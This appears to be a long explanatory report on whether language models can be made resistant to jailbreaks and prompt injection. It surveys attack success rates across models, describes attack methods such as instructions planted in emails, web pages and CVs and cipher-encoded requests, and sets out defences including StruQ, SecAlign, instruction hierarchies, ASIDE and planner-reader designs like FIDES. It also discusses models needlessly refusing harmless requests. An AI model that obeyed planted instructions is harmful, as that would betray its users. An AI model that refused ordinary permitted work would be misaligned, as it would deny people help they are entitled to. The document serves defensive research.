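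In Dutt and colleagues' experiments, the share of responses labelled harmful fell as the filter made more queries, but never reached zero. For a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, it fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a model with 120 billion weights, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. The rate was still falling between 16 and 64 queries in every combination of model and filter that they tabulate, although they interpret the results as levelling off at a floor. They used a list of keywords and patterns to label responses as harmful, so some of those that remained may be harmless text with alarming words in it. Dutt and colleagues do not claim that alignment is impossible, and their results give little reason to think it is.

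### A conditional tradeoff inside the model

A theorem in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) comes closest to the claim that resisting manipulation must reduce usefulness. It concerns the numbers that a model converts its prompt into. A "refusal-escape direction" is a small change to these numbers that moves the model from refusing towards answering, without changing its interpretation of the request as harmful. A model with no such directions would keep refusing until it stopped recognising the harm.

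Chen and colleagues split each of these directions into contributions from different parts of the network. Some parts, such as the steps that rescale the numbers between layers, contribute nothing only if certain equations hold exactly. The functions involved are "real-analytic", a strong form of smoothness, so an equation that does not hold everywhere in a region fails at almost every point in it. For example, the sine function is zero only at isolated points. The parts of the network that do most of the useful computation must therefore cancel these contributions exactly, without disturbing the model's responses to harmless prompts. The theorem describes this conflict between safety and usefulness.

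The theorem applies to a wide class of modern language models, but only under a very strict standard of safety. Under that standard, a direction counts even if it changes the tendency to refuse by a billionth, and a model could have many directions that weak without ever answering a harmful request. The theorem also lets the numbers vary continuously. An attacker who types a prompt has to choose from a fixed set of words and symbols, and may find none that moves the model the way the attacker wants. The theorem also doesn't establish how much usefulness a model would lose by cancelling the contributions. Chen and colleagues therefore call the tradeoff conditional.

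None of these proofs rules out a general model that refuses every hostile prompt of practical length. Wolf's theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the model's bad character lasts and that evidence keeps accumulating. Training might change both, and researchers can check whether it does by measuring how much effort it takes to manipulate successive models.

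## Whether more capable models are harder or easier to manipulate

To test whether more general models are easier to manipulate, researchers need a score for each model's general ability and a measure of how often attackers succeed or how long they take to succeed. The ability score often comes from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. GPQA is only a rough measure of generalization, because a model could answer its questions from what it learned in training and still be poor at picking up a new task from a prompt.

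The result also depends on whether attackers face the model alone or the model with its safeguards. A company that hosts a model can add filters and monitors that users cannot remove, so a test through its public service measures the model and safeguards together. That is the right test for someone choosing a product, but not for the trend claim, which is about the model itself. Most companies report results only from before or only from after they add safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that they should report both.

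### Ten minutes or seven hours

By December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The institute reported a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two leading systems. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the older system help with biological misuse. An expert needed more than seven hours to do the same with the newer system, and had to develop a new jailbreak. This compares only two systems, and biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend most heavily.

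The institute also found that the same model can be much harder to jailbreak for biological requests than for others. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The model's general ability cannot explain a gap like this, because it is the same for both kinds of request. Developers may have put more work into the biological safeguards, or biological misuse may be easier to guard against because fewer harmless requests resemble the harmful ones.

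### What a weak correlation can show

The institute also compared models' GPQA scores with the success rates of attacks from a public contest, and reported an R² of 0.097. This means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success, equivalent to a correlation with a magnitude of 0.31. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the source of the R² figure, reports that the more capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable, which is the opposite of the trend claim.

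A low R² does not prove that ability has no effect. The paper tested the collected attacks on only 19 models, so the measured correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.67 to +0.17. More capable models might therefore be considerably harder to attack, or slightly easier. The data are evidence against a strong tendency for more capable models to be easier to attack, at least given the safeguards the models had at the time.

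Safeguards could still be hiding a tendency for more capable models to be easier to attack. If the developers of the best models added just enough safeguards to cancel this tendency, R² would be zero even though capability strongly affected robustness. R² measures how well capability predicts robustness among existing products, so it cannot show what would happen if a developer made one model more capable and left its defences unchanged.

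A later contest produced almost the same correlation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that 13 models would read. The correlation between ability and attack success was −0.31, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

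Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku (the least capable model), 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus (the most capable). Two Amazon models followed the same pattern. This is mild evidence that more capable models are harder to manipulate, although a developer might also train its best model more carefully against attacks. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

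Gray Swan, a security company, ran both contests with sponsorship from the UK institute and from AI developers whose models were tested. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote the second paper. Participants could not see the models' names, which makes it harder for anyone to favour one developer.

The UK AI Security Institute similarly concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them. It added that more capable systems could even be easier to attack if their defences fall behind. For example, an attacker might communicate with the model in a code that a weaker monitoring program cannot read. This is a practical version of the problem in Ball and colleagues' theorems about filters.

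### Results from 2026

The differences between developers were still large in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,500 attacks on the flagship models of four companies, using requests about chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, explosive and cyber threats. The researchers, who work with FAR.AI, built the attacks by combining 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

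| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

All four were among the most capable models of the time, so general ability is unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold difference in cost. A comparison of two Grok models also suggests that resistance to manipulation depends on specific defensive work. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

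*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." That is a fair reading for attacks with known defences, the only kind the leaderboard covers. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, although they expect these to work best against the most robust models. They also note that their automatic scoring missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. The two models that held up in the test are much better defended than the others, but the test does not establish that they would resist a determined attacker.

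Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more models and newer ones. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed for 54 models on two subjects, chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. Small differences matter when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 50 for an even chance of success at 1.4% per attempt, but only 12 at 5.7%. In a contest that month with 24 models, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

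Newer or more capable models are not always safer. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* ranks GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, fourth of 31 on capability but 24th on security. F5 sells security products, so it benefits if customers worry about such gaps. In the tests for *INFUSE* (2026), hidden instructions compromised GPT-4o-mini in 33.8% of runs and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 41.9%. A model can also ignore an attacker's instructions and still fail at the user's task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of runs, but its success at the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained an attack.

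A model can also look safe because it refuses too much. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Because it counts both, the index is more relevant than a simple attack rate to the claim that safety reduces usefulness.

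The index is less suited to comparing open and closed models. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' services, but ran models with published weights without any safety classifiers. An attacker who has the weights can leave the classifiers out, so this is realistic, but it means comparing some bare models with complete systems. The company developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and its other partners include firms that build models or sell security, such as Gray Swan.

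### Larger models

Earlier research on model size gives conflicting results. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2024. Howe and colleagues found that larger language models without special defensive training were modestly more robust on most tasks, though not reliably. Ren and colleagues found that models pre-trained with more computing power tended to be less robust on jailbreak tests.

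Both could be right. A larger model may be better at recognising a trick, but it can also understand requests that a smaller one cannot. Some jailbreaks write the request in a complicated cipher, and a model that cannot decode the cipher gives a useless answer or none. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that such jailbreaks greatly reduced the performance of the weaker Claude models, and that the loss was smaller in more capable ones. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization.

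The same finding complicates every comparison of attack success rates, because if attacks succeed equally often on two models, the more capable one will usually give the attacker better help. A developer whose models become more capable therefore has to lower the success rate to keep the expected harm the same.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning usually improves their performance. Researchers can therefore make a model more capable by letting it reason longer, without changing its weights, and then attack it again. This is closer to a controlled experiment than comparing models from different companies.

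Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models. In one set of tests, the prompt contained a mathematical problem and a passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker filled the passage with examples of wrong answers, hoping that the model would continue the pattern. More examples made the attack more successful, much as Wolf's theorem would suggest. But for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

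The success rate did not always fall steadily as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed if the model did very little reasoning, apparently because the model could not follow the attacker's pattern. The attack began to work with somewhat more reasoning and failed again with much more. Greater ability first made the model easier to manipulate, then harder. If the same happens with other attacks, the claimed trend could hold over only part of the range of ability, and a single correlation across many models would average the parts where it holds with those where it doesn't.

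Longer reasoning also helped o1-preview resist human attackers. Forty testers looked for prompts that would make the model break its rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The improvement was uneven, since they needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between.

Longer reasoning did not help when the rules were unclear, because a model cannot reliably apply a distinction that its developer has not defined. An attack program could reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule. For example, it could turn a request for help hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. The program soon succeeded however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the scoring and the model's rules.

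Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar limits in 12 open models. They lengthened the models' reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and told the models to ignore any instructions planted in the material they were reading. As its reasoning grew longer, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of the planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference on openly harmful requests.

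When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for malicious content, the result reversed. For one model, the share of runs free of such content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. Each extra token is another chance for forbidden content to appear. If that chance were one in 10,000 per token, the chance of it appearing at least once would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This matters if the attacker can read the reasoning and wants a secret from it, or if the model can take actions while it reasons, but much less if only the final answer has any effect.

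Other tests of reasoning also give mixed results. In the first Gray Swan contest, switching on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning barely changed o3-mini's robustness. In the second, 30% of a set of collected attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) explains the mixed results by proposing that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. If this is right, developers cannot rely on reasoning to replace defensive training.

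### The price of fewer needless refusals

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested whether five activation steering methods could correct these refusals in four small open models without making the models less safe. The table gives the results for the method whose design most directly protects refusals of harmful requests. Each cell gives the rate before and after steering.

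| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses when a jailbreak is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 96% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 72% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

All five methods made all four models easier to jailbreak. A developer who checked only the first two columns would miss this and conclude that steering had worked. The models answered more harmless requests, still refused nearly all plain harmful ones, and did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

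Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in the Qwen model's internal activity. When a harmful request came with a jailbreak, this activity resembled the activity for harmless requests. Steering that made the model more likely to answer harmless requests therefore also made it more likely to answer harmful requests that came with a jailbreak.

They found a similar problem when they steered models to trust information in the prompt over what they had learned in training. The models became better at using corrected facts, but irrelevant or misleading text also influenced them more. This is fairly direct evidence that making a model easier to steer can make it easier to manipulate. However, the models had at most 8 billion weights, and the adjustment was crude because it applied the same change to every input. A method that could tell a disguised request from a harmless one might avoid the tradeoff.

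### Go programs that lose to odd play

A narrow system can be easy to fool. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person but can do nothing else. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo failed to detect the danger in time. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

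In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of such positions, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks researchers already knew about, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

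By the definitions used for language models, this is a crafted input and not manipulation, since a Go player may make any legal move. KataGo also takes no instructions and cannot learn a new task from its input, so its weakness cannot come from these abilities, which make language models useful. The weakness arises because KataGo learned to play well in the positions that usually occur, while an opponent can create unusual ones. Language models probably share this weakness, and greater average ability does not necessarily remove it.

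A Go program should be easy to defend against manipulation, because the rules of Go are exact and the program can practise against as many opponents as its developers can train. It can also always tell its opponent's stones from its own. A language model can't be sure which words come from its user and which come from a stranger, but engineers may be able to design systems that make this clear to it.

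## Keeping instructions apart from the material a model reads

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens. An email assistant's input might consist of the developer's rules, the user's request and three emails from strangers, joined end to end. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "forward" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. Markers can show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. Because instructions and other text share the same sequence, any text that enters it can act as a command.

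*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in early telephone systems. Payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2,600-hertz tone down the line that carried the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, and people used it to make free calls. Engineers stopped this by moving the signals to a separate channel that no sound from a caller could reach. Programmers prevent SQL injection similarly, by sending the database its command and the user's text separately.

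Separation is harder for a language model because it has to understand the data. A database can store the words "delete everything" without interpreting them, but a model that summarises an email has to interpret any instructions in it without following them.

### Marked fields

StruQ gives a model two inputs, a prompt and data. A separate program joins them with special separator tokens after deleting any copies of those tokens from the data. Deleting one copy can bring together the pieces of another, so the program repeats the deletion until nothing changes. The protection depends on outsiders being unable to use the separators.

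The separators alone do not make a model ignore instructions in the data, so Chen and colleagues also trained it to do so. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example included data, they added an instruction from another example to that data and kept the answer to the original prompt as the correct one.

The table shows how often, in tests on 208 tasks, two models with 7 billion weights obeyed a planted instruction to print a particular word.

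| Kind of attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Text that another language model revises repeatedly | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text found by a search that uses the model's weights | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers. A judge preferred Llama's answers to those of an older model 67.6% of the time with StruQ and 67.2% without it. For Mistral, the figures were 78.7% with StruQ and 80.0% without it. But the models were trained only on simple attacks, and their resistance did not fully extend to attacks tailored to each task.

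Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this failure to StruQ's training, which makes the right answer more likely but does not directly make the answer to the planted instruction less likely. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one label lowers the probability of the other, but a language model can write so many different texts that each has a tiny probability. Training could therefore raise the probability of one exact answer from one in a million to one in a thousand and leave the answer the attacker wants as likely as before.

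SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers and minimises

−log σ( β log [π(good) ÷ π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad) ÷ π₀(bad)] )

Here "good" is the answer to the real prompt and "bad" is the answer to the planted instruction. π is the probability that the model gives an answer during this training, π₀ is the probability before it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the average log probability of the bad answer was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

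The researchers then compared the two methods on newer versions of Mistral and Llama. The strongest attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against the undefended models, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. SecAlign did not reduce the quality of ordinary answers, but StruQ lowered Llama's score by about 4.5 points. The SecAlign models had been trained only on simple attacks, so in this case better generalization helped the defender.

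These tests counted an attack as successful only if the reply began with the planted word, so they could miss subtler influence. The result also depended on which attacks existed at the time. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents later attacks, designed around the models' internal structure, that break fine-tuned defences of this kind.

### Ranked sources

To be useful, an assistant must follow some instructions from outside the developer's prompt. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained a model at OpenAI to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message comes first, then the user, then the model's own earlier output, and finally text from tools such as a web search. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a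 customer asks it to, but it should not follow a customer's instruction to sell a car for a dollar.

The researchers taught the first kind of behaviour by splitting requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placing the pieces at different ranks, and rewarding the model for answering as if they had arrived together. They taught the second mostly by training the model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction.

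This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust in every main test, by up to 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model could avoid prompt injection by never following lower-ranked instructions, but this would greatly reduce its ability to follow instructions. They accepted that loss for web pages and tools, training the model to ignore every instruction found there.

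OpenAI's newer version of this training has a more exact rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set of all possible responses and go through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still allowed and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the next source, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not

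Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in French, and a web page contains an instruction to answer in German. The model can satisfy the first two together, so it follows both and ignores the web page's instruction, which conflicts with the user's. Taken literally, however, the rule would let a web page add any instruction that no higher-priority source has ruled out. For example, a planted request to praise one hotel would be allowed unless the user or developer had asked for impartial advice.

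Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model, which looked for conflicting messages that would mislead the current version of GPT-5-Mini. Short programs scored the answers, and some tasks penalised needless refusals. The model's success rate against human attackers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly 12% of attacks still worked, about a third as many as before. It did as well as before on difficult science questions, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats fell slightly, from 71% to 66%, as did a score for how well users would like its style, from 0.46 to 0.40.

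Real systems may have more than four sources to rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that every model tested became less accurate as the number of ranks rose from 6 to 12, and that longer reasoning was unlikely to solve the problem. The tasks with more ranks also contained more conflicts, so the number of ranks may not be the only cause.

Ranking also makes the labels worth attacking. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models learn from ordinary chat data, as well as from deliberate training, to trust text in privileged roles. If an attacker can get a stranger's text labelled as the user's, the model will give it more weight. So as models get better at respecting rank, their safety depends more on the software that assigns the labels.

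### A different representation for data

A separator at the start of an email has to influence how the model treats every word after it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) labels each token instead. The method leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees, replacing each successive pair of numbers (a, b) with (−b, a). The rotation preserves distances between words and adds no weights to the model. An attacker cannot undo it by typing particular text, because the surrounding software decides what to rotate.

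The researchers applied ASIDE to six models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary examples without attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the prompt or the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction when it was in the prompt but not when it was in the data. Models with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than models that had only separators and a written explanation of them. Answer quality changed little, although one Mistral model did worse on one of the two measures.

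Across the six models, ASIDE reduced the average success rate of planted instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. Results on the second benchmark varied widely by model. The rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% for Qwen 3 but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for the smaller Llama 2. Against attacks by the user, ASIDE lowered success rates by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks, by less than three on a third, and not at all on a fourth.

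Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation caused the improvement. When they gave planted instructions in one ASIDE model the unrotated embeddings normally used for real instructions, the model obeyed them almost twice as often. The distinction between instructions and data also has to last through the later layers to be useful. In an earlier design, which adds a learned set of numbers to each data embedding, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer but did much worse at later layers. That design hardly reduced successful attacks on average. ASIDE kept instructions and data easier to tell apart throughout the network.

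ASIDE is good evidence that a model can become better at separating instructions from data without becoming less useful. It does not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the data, because a model can represent a sentence as data and still obey it. The researchers tested single exchanges on existing benchmarks, so the results do not show how well ASIDE would withstand an attack designed specifically for it.

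### A planner that never reads the emails

Engineers can also assume that the model will sometimes obey planted instructions, and design the system to prevent harm when it does. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two copies of a model. One copy plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second copy that has no tools.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Microsoft, called FIDES, and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. In one example, a user asks it to summarise the top three emails in a mailbox and send the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. FIDES handles this request in four steps.

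1. The planner, which has seen only the user's request, calls the email tool.
2. FIDES stores the emails and gives the planner only a name for them, such as EMAILS.
3. The planner asks the reader to summarise EMAILS. FIDES stores the result as SUMMARY, again without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner calls the messaging tool with SUMMARY as the text. FIDES checks its rules, inserts the stored text and sends the message.

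Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the email can also send messages, so it may follow the instruction. In FIDES, only the model that reads the email is exposed to the instruction, and that model cannot send anything.

Ordinary software applies the rules, so they do not depend on a model's judgement. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. One rule blocks any action with consequences if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take it. Another blocks a message if any recipient lacks permission to read its contents. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one email, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Chloe may receive a summary of both.

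In a related design, the planner writes the whole plan as a short computer program before any untrusted text arrives. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, attribute this design to Debenedetti and colleagues, whose system is called CaMeL. For the email task, the program would fetch the emails, pass them to a reader and send the result to a fixed recipient. A hidden instruction cannot add a line to the program, because the planner has already written it. In *SPA* (2026), a more recent system with a similar division between planner and reader, the reader has no tools, cannot see the plan and must answer in a fixed format.

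These designs protect the system's choice of actions much better than the content it produces. An email could still make the model that reads it write an empty or false summary, which the system would deliver to the right person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a reply drafted by that model could carry hidden instructions to a colleague's assistant. FIDES also does not stop people from drawing conclusions from its actions. If it creates a calendar event only when an email requests a meeting, anyone who sees the event can infer that an email requested one.

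### What the guarantee costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES without its rules, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open the stored text. With the rules switched on, none succeeded. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and found that they had not broken the rules.

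The rules also prevented many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four kinds of task, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the ordinary agent with the same rules as FIDES completed 42%, and FIDES, which also hides the text from the planner, completed 50%. Hiding the text therefore recovered only about a fifth of the performance lost to the rules.

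Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing the names of stored items. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably lose less. But many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to make a payment, which the rules forbid.

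Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of actions solves it whatever the data are. Summarising three emails and sending the result is data-independent, because the planner makes the same calls whatever the emails contain. The difficult tasks are data-dependent, meaning that different data require different actions. These made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks.

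FIDES can handle some of them by letting a very small amount of information through. If the user wants a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the planner can send the reader a yes-or-no question and receive only the answer. If the answer is yes, the reader stores the meeting's details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker can force a false "yes", but could get the same result by sending a genuine-looking invitation. The planner could also offer a choice of three actions, which lets through about 1.6 bits. The AgentDojo tests of FIDES did not include these restricted answers, so the figures above do not show how well they work.

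A short menu works only if the planner can list the options in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to install unfamiliar software by following an online guide. The planner has to read the guide to find the steps, which exposes the planner to anything hidden there. The reader could learn the procedure but has no tools to carry it out. In-context learning from untrusted text can therefore still shape what the system writes, but it mostly can't shape the system's actions.

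Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for narrower purposes. These narrower agents still lose some useful abilities. In one example, an assistant writes a database query without ever seeing the result. Nothing hidden in the database can mislead it, but it also can't notice that the query failed to answer the question and try another.

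This is some of the clearest evidence that making a system harder to manipulate makes it less general, but it applies to a guarantee that holds however badly the model behaves. SecAlign and ASIDE had little effect on usefulness, but they only made attacks less likely to succeed.

### When the user is the attacker

All of these planners treat the user's request as trusted. This makes sense for an email assistant, which can only do what its user could already do. But a customer may want a shop's chatbot to grant a discount or reveal another customer's order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot should turn the customer's message into a database query, then delete the message before writing its reply. The message then cannot affect the wording of the reply, so the reply also cannot reflect any harmless request that the query left out. A stricter design would only let the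 chatbot choose from a list of approved actions, but this would give up most of a language model's flexibility.

Separation helps even less against jailbreaks, because the request in a jailbreak is correctly labeled and only its content is forbidden. In a prompt injection, the instruction itself may be harmless. StruQ gives the example of a job applicant who hides the instruction "print 10" in a CV that a model is scoring. No filter for dangerous content would flag those words, but a label showing where they came from is enough to identify the problem.

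Ranking sources helps somewhat, because a developer can put safety rules above the user's requests. Guo and colleagues' training reduced GPT-5-Mini's unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7% when its system message contained such rules. But the model still has to recognise that a request breaks the rules, and it can't tell that from the request's source.

### A steering channel built in from the start

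Users' messages can also override behaviour that the developer wants a model to keep. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, tried to prevent this by adding a separate steering channel to a model during pre-training, before it had learned to rely on text alone for guidance.

They start from the idea, familiar from Xie and Wolf's work, that a model infers from the text so far what kind of text it is continuing. If a model learned from Wikipedia and Reddit, the probability of the next word is

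p(word | text) = Σ p(word | text, source) × p(source | text)

Suppose a certain insult has a probability of 1% on Wikipedia and 20% on Reddit. If the text so far implies a 90% chance that the source is Wikipedia and a 10% chance that it is Reddit, the insult has a probability of 2.9%. An attacker who adds enough Reddit-like sentences to raise the chance of Reddit to 90% raises the insult's probability to 18.1%. But if a separate input identifies the source as Wikipedia, Reddit no longer contributes to the insult's probability. The added sentences then can't work by changing the model's guess about the source, which is how hostile text takes effect in Wolf's theorem.

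The researchers used 844 groups of features in place of two sources, obtaining them by running a sparse autoencoder on another model. They divided documents into short segments and labelled each with features that were present or absent. One part of the new model reads these labels, and another part writes the text, using the labels without being able to change them. The researchers also spliced documents together, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and forced the model to rely on the labels.

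The resulting model has about 3 billion weights. Castillo and colleagues steered it towards 50 concepts, one at a time, while a second language model looked for text that, when added to the prompt, would remove the concept from the answers. The model kept 92% of its original concept score when the steering signal came from examples, and 88% when it came from a one-sentence description. Two ordinary models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, kept 26% and 19% when steered by instructions in the prompt.

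The separate channel does not account for the whole difference. Two versions of Pythia, an ordinary model with 2.8 billion weights, kept 85% and 73% after fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrated the steering. The channel made more difference against an attacker that learned from experience, which removed 21 of 47 concepts from one version of Pythia and 11 of 33 from the other, but only 2 of 37 and 1 of 33 from the new model. In a smaller experiment that allows a closer comparison, a model with the channel and 412 million weights scored at least 1.25 out of 2 after every attack on its input, while an ordinary model with 399 million weights and the same training data scored at most 0.83.

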